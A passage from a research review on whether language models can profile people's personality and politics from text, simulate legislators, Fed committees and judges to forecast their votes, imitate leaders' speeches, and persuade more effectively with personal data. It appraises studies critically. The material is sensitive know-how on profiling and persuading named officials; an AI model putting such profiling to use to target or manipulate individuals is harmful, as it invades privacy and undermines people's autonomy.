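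In a direct comparison with an older model, however, human raters did better. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four letters of about 200 words, such as a complaint and an apology. The participants' partners and two outsiders rated the participants' personalities, and both groups consistently beat GPT-4. A current model might do better, but Wright and colleagues' results don't show that it would.

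### The interview studies

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave four models the text of interviews and got much worse results, with no trait correlation above 0.25. One possible reason is that they removed punctuation and common English words from the text. Standard lists of such words include "I", "was" and "not", so removing them would turn "I was not angry" into "angry".

That probably isn't the main reason, because a second study kept the interviews in conversational form and the results were no better. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the 518 interviews that had complete questionnaires. Correlations between GPT-5 mini's zero-shot ratings and self-reports ranged from −0.09 to 0.16. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

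They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on examples with known answers. They used about 80% of the participants for training and tested the model on the rest, about 104 people. Over two training runs, the best correlations were 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.42 for neuroticism. The correlation for extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, and for openness it was slightly negative in both.

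The correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness is surprisingly high. The questionnaire's reliability for that trait was 0.69, which limits any correlation with its scores to about √0.69, or 0.83. To reach 0.72, the model's estimates, based on a few minutes of talk about stressful events, would have needed a correlation of about 0.86 with the trait itself.

The model may have learned to recognise groups instead. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each study had its own interview questions, so a transcript usually shows which group the speaker belongs to. If the groups' average questionnaire scores differed, a model could get a good correlation by predicting the group average for each person, much as it could rate politicians by party.

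A simpler statistical model that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the interviews also gave results consistent with this explanation. Its average correlation was 0.31 after training on 82 people and 0.27 after training on all 414. A model should need many examples to learn subtle signs of personality, but few to tell firefighters from students. The researchers instead suggest that more data didn't help because they had not tuned the model's settings.

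The participants' own scores were also oddly low, averaging 2.63 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness, although people usually rate themselves above the midpoint on both. If one of the five studies had administered or scored the form differently, zero-shot ratings would look poor, while a fine-tuned model could learn the difference and look excellent. Reporting the correlations separately for each study would help show whether this happened.

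### Why the results differ

| Study | Text | People | Scoring | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | – | Zero-shot | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook activity | 1,214 | Zero-shot, two models averaged | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought | Part of 160 | Zero-shot, seven models | 0.415 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | 518 | Zero-shot | −0.09 to 0.16 |
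| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | About 104 | Fine-tuned | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided conversations | 33 | Zero-shot | 0.38 to 0.58 |

The results depend heavily on whether the text was meant to reveal personality. Matšenas and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, starting from questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. It could ask follow-up questions when an answer was unclear. A second model then read all the conversations and scored the person's traits, and the researchers compared these scores with those from a 50-question form.

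The study had only 33 participants, so the true value of its best correlation, 0.58 for extraversion, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.77. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits, but they only found no significant difference between the average scores, and such a small study could easily miss a real one. Participants rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but Forer's students gave similar ratings to text from an astrology book.

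A larger experiment by Peters and colleagues suggests that guided conversation helps a model infer personality. As Di Cursi and colleagues describe it, 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4, which then estimated their traits. When the chatbot's task was to assess their personality, its estimates correlated with their questionnaire scores at about 0.45 on average. The estimates were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People asking for help with a task evidently reveal less about themselves than people answering questions about how they behave.

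Written questions have a similar effect. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that questions aimed at a particular trait produced more accurate scores than general ones, because people's answers contained more information about that trait. Video diary prompts can be just as direct. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), which uses Wright and colleagues' scoring method, participants described the most significant event of their day, how they behaved and how they felt, in recordings that averaged only about 120 words.

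The length of a text seems to matter less than its content. In Zhu and colleagues' 2025 study, GPT-4.1 Mini did little better with the full interview, about 3,000 words on average, than with the first 100 words. Extra text helps most when it adds separate evidence, such as how someone behaved on another day.

The scoring method also matters. Chawota and colleagues found that fine-tuned scores matched self-reports best and zero-shot scores worst, although every method showed some validity. Wigler and colleagues cite work by Speer with 904 people in which a fine-tuned model reached 0.53.

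Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict how evaluators would rate the written answers, and the average correlation was 0.83. Since the models predicted these ratings well, much of the error in predicting self-reports probably comes from differences between what people write and how they describe themselves on a form, and a more capable model could not remove all of that error.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models, which had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. For each text, the model had to say whether a trait was present or absent. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the best programs that predate large language models. Some of the small models returned invalid answers.

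These negative results are weaker evidence against profiling than they first appear. The simpler of the two prompts told the models to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person". Someone can write a gloomy post without being neurotic, so a model that followed the instruction could still be marked wrong. The typical Reddit post was also only 25 words long. The study is good evidence against using a small model to judge someone from a single post, but it doesn't show how well the same model would do with a hundred pages of interviews.

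### Inferring political views

Models infer political leanings more successfully than personality, even from text about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o and a small Llama model classify about 3,500 Debate.org users and 2,000 Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats based on their posts. Using only posts in non-political categories, GPT-4o achieved F1 scores of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

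GPT-4o did better on Reddit when the researchers combined each user's texts and relied on those where the model was most confident. Its score rose from 0.606 on individual texts, each containing a user's comments in one community, to 0.799. Religion, economics and science were more informative subjects than sport and fashion. References to Tesla or Taylor Swift could also be revealing, because both have become politicised.

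The Reddit users were probably easier to classify than most people. The researchers chose members of two partisan communities whose comments other members had rated highly, so most were presumably committed supporters. People with weak or mixed views would be harder to classify.

Profiling a legislator this way would add nothing, since her party is public. It could be more informative about a central banker or chief executive who avoids taking sides. But a guess based on what kind of people mention Tesla is still a stereotype, and it doesn't show the central banker's views on interest rates.

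### Overconfidence and flattering ratings

In the political study, GPT-4o's confidence helped predict its accuracy. It did about as well as chance where it was least confident, and its F1 score was above 0.8 where it was most confident. The evidence for personality is less encouraging. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) tested GPT-4 on existing collections of text. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, asking the model how confident it was produced unreliable answers and made its trait estimates worse.

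A model that must return a number will usually return one, whether it has 100 words of text or 3,000. Di Cursi and colleagues report that GPT-4 often refused or avoided the task, which they attribute to its safety restrictions. Declining to judge was arguably the right response to a 25-word post, but a test that allows only "present" or "absent" can't give credit for it.

Models also tend to rate people too favourably. In the Czech experiment, GPT-4 often rated traits as high and rarely as low. Zhu and colleagues' models placed far too many people in the top range for agreeableness and conscientiousness, although the participants' unusually low scores may partly explain this. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) reports a study in which six chatbots and ten people judged the writers of short self-descriptions. The chatbots rated the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem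 than the human judges did.

In the Italian Facebook study, both models did the opposite for two traits, rating users as much less agreeable and conscientious than the users rated themselves. The users may have rated themselves too favorably, or people may seem less diligent on Facebook than they are elsewhere. Whether a model's ratings seem too favorable therefore depends partly on the ratings used for comparison.

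An error that is the same for everyone doesn't change how people rank, but it would still mislead someone who wants to know whether a single minister is agreeable enough to compromise. In the Italian study, the models' estimates of conscientiousness were off by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random numbers.

### Applying the results to politicians

Correlations are usually lower in a group whose members are similar, an effect called range restriction. Very shy people seldom run for office, for example, so politicians probably vary less in extraversion than the public does.

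If r is the correlation among the public and u is the politicians' spread on the trait as a fraction of the public's, the correlation among politicians is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose a model's ratings correlate with extraversion at 0.4 among the public, and politicians have 60% of the usual spread. Then

r′ = (0.4 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.36) ≈ 0.25

The formula separates the model's ratings into signal (the part that follows the trait) and noise. With both measures scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the signal has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the noise 0.92. Politicians' traits vary less, so among them the signal's standard deviation falls to 0.24, while the noise stays the same. This lowers the model's chance of putting someone on the correct side of the group's average from 63% to 58%.

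The 60% figure is only an illustration. Politicians' higher average scores on a trait don't show that their scores vary less than the public's. If politicians varied more than the public on some trait, such as ruthlessness, the same formula would give a higher correlation. The calculation also assumes that the model infers personality from politicians' words as accurately as from anyone else's.

That assumption is optimistic, because politicians choose their words for an audience, often with a speechwriter's help. The best results for ordinary people came from asking them directly how they had behaved and felt. A minister's budget speech contains little information of that kind, and she may have rehearsed her interview answers.

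Profilers will also have trouble using fine-tuning, the most accurate scoring method, because it requires text and trusted personality scores from hundreds of people, and few politicians will supply the scores. A profiler could fine-tune a model on ordinary people instead, but the model might learn signs of personality that don't carry over to parliamentary speech. Without fine-tuning, the profiler would have to use zero-shot scoring, which did worst in Chawota and colleagues' comparison.

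Staff can now use language models to draft or polish a politician's text, which could remove some of the remaining evidence. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of rewriting by having GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini correct or rephrase existing texts, including speeches by 710 members of Congress and essays by 2,348 people who had taken a Big Five test. They trained programs to predict authors' characteristics from the original texts, then tested the programs on the rewritten versions.

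Rewriting made the predictions slightly less accurate, but the declines were rarely significant. Some links between kinds of words and authors' traits disappeared, which is a bigger problem for methods that count words, such as Leadership Trait Analysis, than for methods that consider a whole passage.

These results are reassuring only about light editing. The evidence on personality came from the essays, while the congressional speeches were used to test predictions of party, age and gender. In every case a person had written the original, so its content and examples survived the editing. If a model drafts a speech from three bullet points, the minister may have contributed little that could reveal her personality.

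AI drafting could also give a false impression of a minister. Wigler and colleagues gave models detailed personality descriptions based on 290 real people's questionnaires and had the models write life stories in character. Other models then scored the stories without seeing the descriptions, and their scores correlated with the original questionnaires at 0.75 on average. That is much higher than most results from people's own writing, because the stories were written to express the traits. The result suggests that if staff asked a model to make a minister sound warm and patient, another model might conclude that she was.

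Without such instructions, a model may add its own personality traits to the text it drafts. The Mainz study found that seven language models' self-descriptions showed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than those of 70 people. If some of these traits carried over into speeches, politicians who used the same model would seem more alike and more pleasant than they are. But self-descriptions are very different from speeches, and neither study tested political text.

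The main advantage of profiling politicians is the amount of material. A minister may have left twenty years of speeches and interviews, while Marengo and colleagues had an average of fewer than 100 Facebook entries per person over two years. Averaging ratings from many occasions reduces the effect of a bad week or an unusual topic. If each year's ratings correlate with the trait at r, and with another year's ratings at s, then the average of k years' ratings correlates with the trait at

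r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)s)

In the Italian study, one year's ratings of extraversion correlated with self-reports at about 0.20, and the two years' ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.23 with self-reports for the two years combined, which is what Marengo and colleagues found. For twenty years it predicts only 0.26, and the limit for any number of years is also about 0.26 (0.20 / √0.57).

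The limit exists because the models make some of the same mistakes on each year's text. A minister who always speaks from the same cautious departmental script may seem cautious every year, and another decade of her speeches won't correct that. Different kinds of material, such as unscripted committee hearings or letters from before she entered politics, would probably help more.

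## Forecasts of what named decision-makers will do

The user of a minister's profile mostly wants to know what she will do next, whether the profile comes from twenty years of speeches or a single interview. Psychologists tried to make such predictions long before language models existed, and a few of them later checked the results.

In 1991 David Winter, Margaret Hermann, Walter Weintraub and Stephen Walker, who had each worked on a different way of scoring leaders' words, jointly published profiles of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev. In a follow-up article the same year, they compared their predictions with events. Winter describes the outcome in his chapter in *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003).

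The profile described Bush as a peacemaker who was "not prone to seek political ends through violence and war," yet he went to war with Iraq in January 1991. It also described him as impulsive and inclined to react with defensive anger when threatened by someone he saw as unlike himself. Winter and colleagues thought this fitted his response to Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, and concluded that he had fought the war in ways consistent with the profile.

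A profile with both of these elements would also have fitted peace. Winter answers that predictions about leaders must always take an "if/then" form, because no profiler can foresee the situations leaders will face. That is reasonable, but as with Post's forecast about Saddam, nobody can score such a prediction unless its author defines the "if" beforehand. A prediction such as "If a foreign leader seizes territory from an American partner, Bush will use force within a year" could have turned out wrong. The chapter does not report how many predictions came true and how many did not.

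Bush's personality could at least have affected his decision. The US Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47, so another president might well have waited longer for sanctions to work.

Gorbachev's case is weaker evidence. Hermann classed him as a "developmental" leader, one who wants to improve his country and will accept foreign help to do so. Winter counts this as a striking confirmation of Hermann's model. But Gorbachev had been publicly reforming the Soviet Union since the mid-1980s, so anyone following the news could have predicted that he would continue. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

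### Trait scores and foreign policy

Winter's chapter also collects studies of larger groups of leaders. A strong power motive, nationalism, distrust and dominance tend to go with war and hostile policies, while trust, extraversion and a desire for friendly relations tend to go with cooperation. Many of the studies concern integrative complexity, the degree to which a speaker recognises different points of view and connects them. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock found more of it in communications from three crises that ended peacefully than from two that ended in war.

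The pattern has exceptions. In United Nations speeches about the Middle East, complexity fell before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, but it also fell in 1976, when no war followed. Japanese documents from the last months of 1941 showed no such decline before the attack on Pearl Harbor. A later study of nine surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, did find that the attackers' complexity fell in the preceding months.

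These results could be useful as a warning sign without revealing much about anyone's personality. A leader who has already decided to fight has less reason to weigh the other side's arguments in public, so the decision may cause the simpler language. Or the crisis may cause both the decision and the simpler language.

Researchers can separate the influence of a person's traits from that of circumstances by comparing people who faced the same decision. Lloyd Etheredge did this with foreign policy disagreements among American presidents and their advisers between 1898 and 1968. Judges rated each man's traits from biographical excerpts with the names removed. The men they rated as dominant tended to argue for threats, ultimatums or war, and those they rated as extraverted tended to favour cooperation with the Soviet Union.

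Because the opponents in each dispute faced the same crisis, the crisis alone can't explain why they disagreed. But the biographers, like the insiders who rated US senators, already knew how their subjects had behaved. Etheredge avoided that problem in a separate study of more than 200 American officials, who took personality tests and then responded to the same hypothetical crises. Dominant and competitive men again favoured force more often. But their answers had no consequences, and even in a real crisis an adviser's argument is only one influence on what the government does.

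### Measuring skill over a baseline

Language models are easier to score on routine decisions, where they can make thousands of predictions, than on a pair of presidential profiles. But routine decisions are often predictable without a profile.

Suppose that in 1,000 votes by members of some parliament, party alone predicts 92% correctly and a simulation of each member predicts 93%. The usual measure of skill is

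skill = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the simulation's accuracy and b is the baseline's. Here it is 0.01 / 0.08, or one eighth. The party rule makes 80 mistakes and the simulation makes 70, so the simulation has removed one eighth of the remaining error.

If members can only vote for or against, those 80 mistakes are the votes in which a member broke with their party. Suppose the simulation predicts 50 rebellions and 30 of them happen. It has then missed 50 of the 80 real rebellions and raised 20 false alarms, and those 70 mistakes give the 93%. Its list of predicted rebels would be useful to a party whip, since the party rule can't identify any rebels.

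But the evidence for the improvement is weak. If the simulation and the party rule were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. The uncertainty is probably greater than this suggests, because rebellions cluster on the same few bills.

### Simulated legislators

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models play 710 members of the parliament in 47 important votes from 2024. Each prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of similar national parties). It also included speeches on the proposal from the groups' representatives, without the speakers' names or affiliations. The model had to vote for, vote against or abstain.

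The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.793. Since 77% of the real votes were in favour, predicting "for" every time would have scored 0.666. The model almost never predicted an abstention and did worst on the far left and the right.

Given only the member's name, a smaller model scored 0.681, barely above the baseline. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding all the other details raised it only to 0.728. A longer biography from Wikipedia didn't help the large models either. These biographies are not psychological profiles, but these results suggest that the simulations worked mainly by inferring which side the member's party was likely to take.

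Kreutner and colleagues report that simulated members departed from their group's position about as often as real ones. Whether the same members departed matters more for profiling, since a simulation could match the overall rate while being wrong about who departed.

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) used language models to predict the votes of 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each simulated member had a profile with personal details, facts about the district, bills they had sponsored and 20 of their past votes. The program first predicted how party leaders and other influential members would vote, then gave those predictions to the other simulated members. With GPT-4o-mini, 91.3% to 92.1% of the predictions were correct, depending on how the researchers divided the data.

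The best earlier program, which learned from voting records and social media, was 86.5% accurate with little training data and 91.7% accurate with the most. The language model's advantage is therefore large for new legislators with short records and tiny for established ones. Li and colleagues did not report how accurate predictions from party alone would have been. Removing the personal details, which include party, lowered accuracy by about nine points, while removing the facts about the district lowered it by less than one point.

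The program also gives reasons for the votes it predicts. One simulated Republican supports a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps because of his respect for the military, the veterans in his district and his party leaders' endorsement. Predicting his vote correctly required little knowledge of him, however sensible these reasons sound, because few members of either party would oppose such a coin.

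Party discipline and constituency interests also strongly influence the simulated legislators in *PoliticalSim* (2026), where researchers can switch each mechanism on or off. This shows that models reproduce what political scientists expect of legislators in general, but not that they can predict what a particular legislator will do.

### Simulated central bankers and judges

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, announces a clear decision about eight times a year. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee's 16 scheduled meetings in 2023 and 2024. The best version of the simulation predicted 15 decisions exactly. For the other, it predicted the right direction but was off by a quarter of a percentage point. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of the meetings, so always predicting no change would have been right 56% of the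 time.

This accuracy is impressive but has little to do with profiles. The program simulated three types of member, such as "Academic Balancers", which the researchers derived from groups of past members. It also received the probabilities of each outcome implied by financial markets. Investors usually anticipate the decision by the last days before a meeting, so the natural baseline is the outcome they consider most likely. Hou and colleagues instead compare their program with other forecasting programs, including a simple statistical model that got the direction right only 31% of the time.

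Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, model individual committee members and cover far more meetings, 218 between 2000 and June 2026. Their simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold interest rates in 91% of them. An earlier draft by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) helps show what the simulated discussion contributes by comparing a language-model debate with a purely statistical voting model for the July 2025 meeting. They started both from the same beliefs about each member's preferred interest rate. The debate produced a rate of 4.42% and the statistical model 4.38%, both inside the range the committee chose.

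Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, describes the gap between the two as the effect of deliberation, which the simulation was built to study. This effect was very small in that meeting. Most of the forecast came from the starting beliefs, and an analyst can infer many of those from members' recent speeches about interest rates without knowing anything about their temperament.

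The table shows how much of each baseline's error the simulations removed. For the European Parliament, this is the share of the gap between the baseline's F1 score and a perfect 1 that the simulations closed. For Kazinnik and Sinclair, the baseline is the share of meetings from 2004 to 2024 that left rates unchanged, which was 65% according to Hou and colleagues.

| Simulation | Result | Baseline | Error removed | Tougher baseline |
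|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutner and colleagues | 0.793 | 0.666 (always "for") | 38% | National party's position |
| Li and colleagues, least training data | 91.8% | 86.5% (earlier program) | 39% | Party |
| Li and colleagues, most training data | 92.1% | 91.7% (earlier program) | 5% | Party |
| Hou and colleagues | 94% | 56% (no change) | 86% | Market expectations |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 91% | 65% (no change) | 74% | Market expectations |

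A committee's decision also reveals little about its individual members. If eleven members vote to hold rates and one dissents, a simulation in which all twelve vote to hold correctly predicts the decision and 92% of the votes, but it misses the dissent, which was the only vote in doubt.

In 2023 Sil Hamilton trained nine small language models, each on the written opinions of one US Supreme Court justice, and had them vote on 96 real cases. Together they predicted the court's decisions better than chance, but so would always predicting a reversal, because the court overturns about two-thirds of the rulings it reviews.

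### When the model already knows the answer

A model that has read about a decision in its training text can "predict" it from memory. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of half the meetings in a test and guesses "no change" for the rest, and that guess is right for 56% of them. The model will score 78% without any ability to forecast.

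The risk that a model remembers the outcomes is obvious for *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), which simulated the Federal Reserve's 2018 meetings with models trained years afterwards. It also affects the more recent tests. The first version of GPT-4o, which Hou and colleagues used, had training text up to October 2023, by which time six of their sixteen meetings had taken place. They argue that their program reasons from the economic data it receives, and that it beat models relying on memory alone. That result shows that the data helped, but the program could have used memory as well.

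Li and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers, which lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 90.8%. Swapping the names of legislators with opposing views lowered it to 90.1%. So the accuracy did not come simply from memorised voting records. The model could still have identified a bill from its text and used memorised information about which party supported it. The profiles could also have leaked information, because they drew on Wikipedia pages as they stood in March 2024. For any vote before then, the page might describe something the legislator did afterwards.

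The cleanest solution is to test only decisions made after the model's training ended. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama because its developers gave a cut-off date before the first vote. However, the researchers could not verify that date, and the parliament may have voted on similar proposals earlier. Kazinnik and Sinclair found similar accuracy before and after their model's cut-off, which is encouraging, but a year provides only about eight meetings, so one wrong forecast changes that year's accuracy by more than twelve percentage points. Researchers could remove most of the doubt by publishing every forecast before the decision is made.

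### What a long private interview adds

Public records may contain too little about a person. To test how much better a model does with rich private material, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for roughly two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as the person interviewed. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

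The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, the simulation would get 68% right. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached about 71%, so using the interview closed nearly half of the remaining gap to 100%.

A shorter interview can do almost as well if the questions are good. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 357 people that took 34 minutes on average and used 32 questions designed to bring out personality. Simulations based on the answers had average correlations of 0.43 to 0.52 with the participants' own personality questionnaires, depending on the model. Park and colleagues' longer interviews did slightly better for neuroticism (0.68 against 0.63) and conscientiousness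 (0.52 against 0.46), but worse for the other three traits.

These figures suggest what a profiler might achieve with a cooperative subject, not with only a minister's rehearsed public interviews to work from. The simulations also predicted survey answers, and someone can tell an interviewer that they favour higher taxes without taking the political risk of voting for them a month before an election.

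### Sounding like a leader

Other researchers check whether a model can talk like a particular leader. The Digital Presidents project checks a model's imitations of presidents against Leadership Trait Analysis and operational code scores. According to the University at Albany, the model looks up relevant passages from a president's real statements before it writes. A close match could therefore partly reflect copying, because a model that reuses the president's phrases also repeats the words that these methods count.

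Word counts easily distinguished earlier imitations from real speeches. Savoy (2024), in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to write State of the Union addresses for six presidents from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden. Although the prompts included the real address for that year, "we" and related words made up 8.3% of GPT-4o's text, compared with 4.2% of the presidents', and neither model ever wrote "she". GPT-4o used "I" and "my" about half as often as the presidents did, which matters for Leadership Trait Analysis because it scores self-confidence from those words.

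The imitations also resembled each other. In Savoy's earlier study, *GPT as ghostwriter at the White House* (2024), words of six or more letters made up 26% to 30% of four presidents' speeches, but 37% to 38% of GPT-3.5's versions. Newer models can probably do better, since these patterns are simple to correct.

Readers don't easily notice such differences. In *ChatGPT for President!*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) compared GPT-4's speeches with those of French and Italian politicians, looking at claims presented as if everyone already accepted them. A politician who promises to "start building" a powerful Europe, for instance, implies that nobody has begun. GPT-4 used the same device more repetitively, but Garassino and colleagues say the repetition is hard to spot unaided. Kreutner and colleagues cite a study in which people often found a model's impersonations of public figures more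 authentic than the figures' real answers.

A model can imitate a politician convincingly and still predict their choice wrongly. In the European Parliament experiment, some simulated members gave plausible arguments that drew on facts from the real politician's life, then voted the opposite way from that politician. An analyst questioning one of the CIA's virtual leaders could not tell such an answer from a correct one. Imitating a leader requires a large sample of their speech, but predicting their choice also requires knowing their options, what their advisers have told them and what they will have to give up, much of which is secret at the time.

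### Rare decisions

Personality probably matters most in crises, and those are the hardest decisions to score. In *The Effects of Powerful Individuals*, Hermann and colleagues cite research showing that, even in democracies, an international crisis tends to loosen the usual restraints on leaders and let them act more on their own view of events. A minister would have much more freedom during a run on the banks than in a routine vote on a budget amendment.

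A forecaster who is right 70% of the time needs nearly 50 yes-or-no forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than a coin flip, but a finance minister may face only one banking crisis in her career. Accuracy is also a bad measure when the event is rare. If 2% of some kind of dispute leads to war, a forecaster who always predicts peace is right 98% of the time but misses every war.

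Forecasters therefore give probabilities and often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst who knows only the base rate always gives war a 2% chance, while a profiler raises it to 20% for one aggressive leader. If war breaks out, the profiler scores 0.64 and the analyst 0.96. If it doesn't, the profiler scores 0.04 and the analyst 0.0004. Over many such warnings, the profiler has the better average score if more than 11% of them end in war.

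One warning can't show whether that is true, because even a well-calibrated 20% forecast of war is followed by peace four times out of five. Researchers would have to pool forecasts about many leaders, recording the probabilities before each crisis ends. That could show whether a profiling method works in general, but not whether its profile of this minister is accurate.

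## Experiments on whether a profile makes persuasion work better

Even if a profile can't forecast what a minister will decide in a crisis, it might help someone influence her by suggesting which arguments would appeal to her. The relevant question is whether a language model's message changes people's minds more when the model knows something about them. Experiments often merge this with the question of whether the message changes their minds at all.

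Suppose 30% of people support a proposal after reading nothing, 40% after reading a generic message from a model, and 42% after reading one tailored to their profiles. The tailored message raised support by 12 points, but only 2 of those came from using the profile. An experimenter who left out the generic message might credit the profile with all 12.

Some experiments vary more than the personalisation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, cite an experiment in which people gave more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after an impersonal one on an unrelated subject. The change of subject alone could explain that result.

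*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. But the model received personal information in only one of the seven studies.

A model can also have an advantage over human writers when it knows nothing about the reader. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people ads tailored to openness or neuroticism. People preferred the AI's ads to human experts' 51.1% of the time, not a significant difference. In a second experiment with 800 people, the ads used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority and scarcity, and people preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time, a clear advantage. The two experiments used different ads, so the difference in results doesn't show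 that tailoring hurts.

### The evidence for an advantage

In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues published seven influential experiments using ads and political appeals that GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote for people with particular traits. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that people found messages more persuasive when they matched their traits, especially for extraversion and openness. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were significant.

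Many of these tests asked people to choose between ads written for opposite personalities. Such a test can show whether personality affects which ad people prefer, but not whether a tailored ad works better than a generic one. The last experiment included generic ads. Its 297 participants had filled in a Big Five questionnaire months earlier, and the model tailored each ad to the person's most extreme trait. Participants said how much they would pay for a product but did not have to buy it. Those who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, although the plausible range ran from almost nothing to about $230. For a pair of trainers, the gain was about $5 and not significant.

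The most-cited figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated social and political issues online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

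The odds of persuasion were 81% higher when people debated GPT-4 with their personal information than when they debated a human without it. This comparison changes both the opponent and the information available. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 1.81 / 2.81, or 64%, of the time. Compared with the same human baseline, the odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without personal information and 16% lower for humans with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

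The estimated effect of giving GPT-4 personal information is the ratio of its two results, 1.81 / 1.22, or about 49% higher odds. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the personal information may have had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

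The 81% figure is still cited as a measure of the effect of personalisation. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cited it as evidence of a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization", without mentioning that the comparison was with a human persuader.

### The evidence for little or no advantage

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the person's explanation of it. In the other two, they trained models on this information together with nine demographic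 and political facts about each person.

Without personal information, a conversation moved people by about 8.5 points. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point. This added effect is real, but it is only about a twentieth the size of the effect without personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues got a larger gain, 2.3 points, just by changing the instruction from "be as persuasive as you can" to one that stressed facts and evidence.

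In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on the teaching of controversial subjects in schools (1,819). Some people read a generic message, some read a message tailored to their demographic and political answers, and others had a conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. All three moved opinions, and most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference between the generic and tailored messages, in experiments that could reliably have detected a difference of about two points.

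Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had reached a similar result the year before, using messages tailored to demographic data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say this doesn't prove that personalisation fails, because they tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected their result to be a lower bound on the effect of personalisation. The 2025 experiments used many more models and richer information, and the gain was still small.

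### Why the experiments seem to disagree

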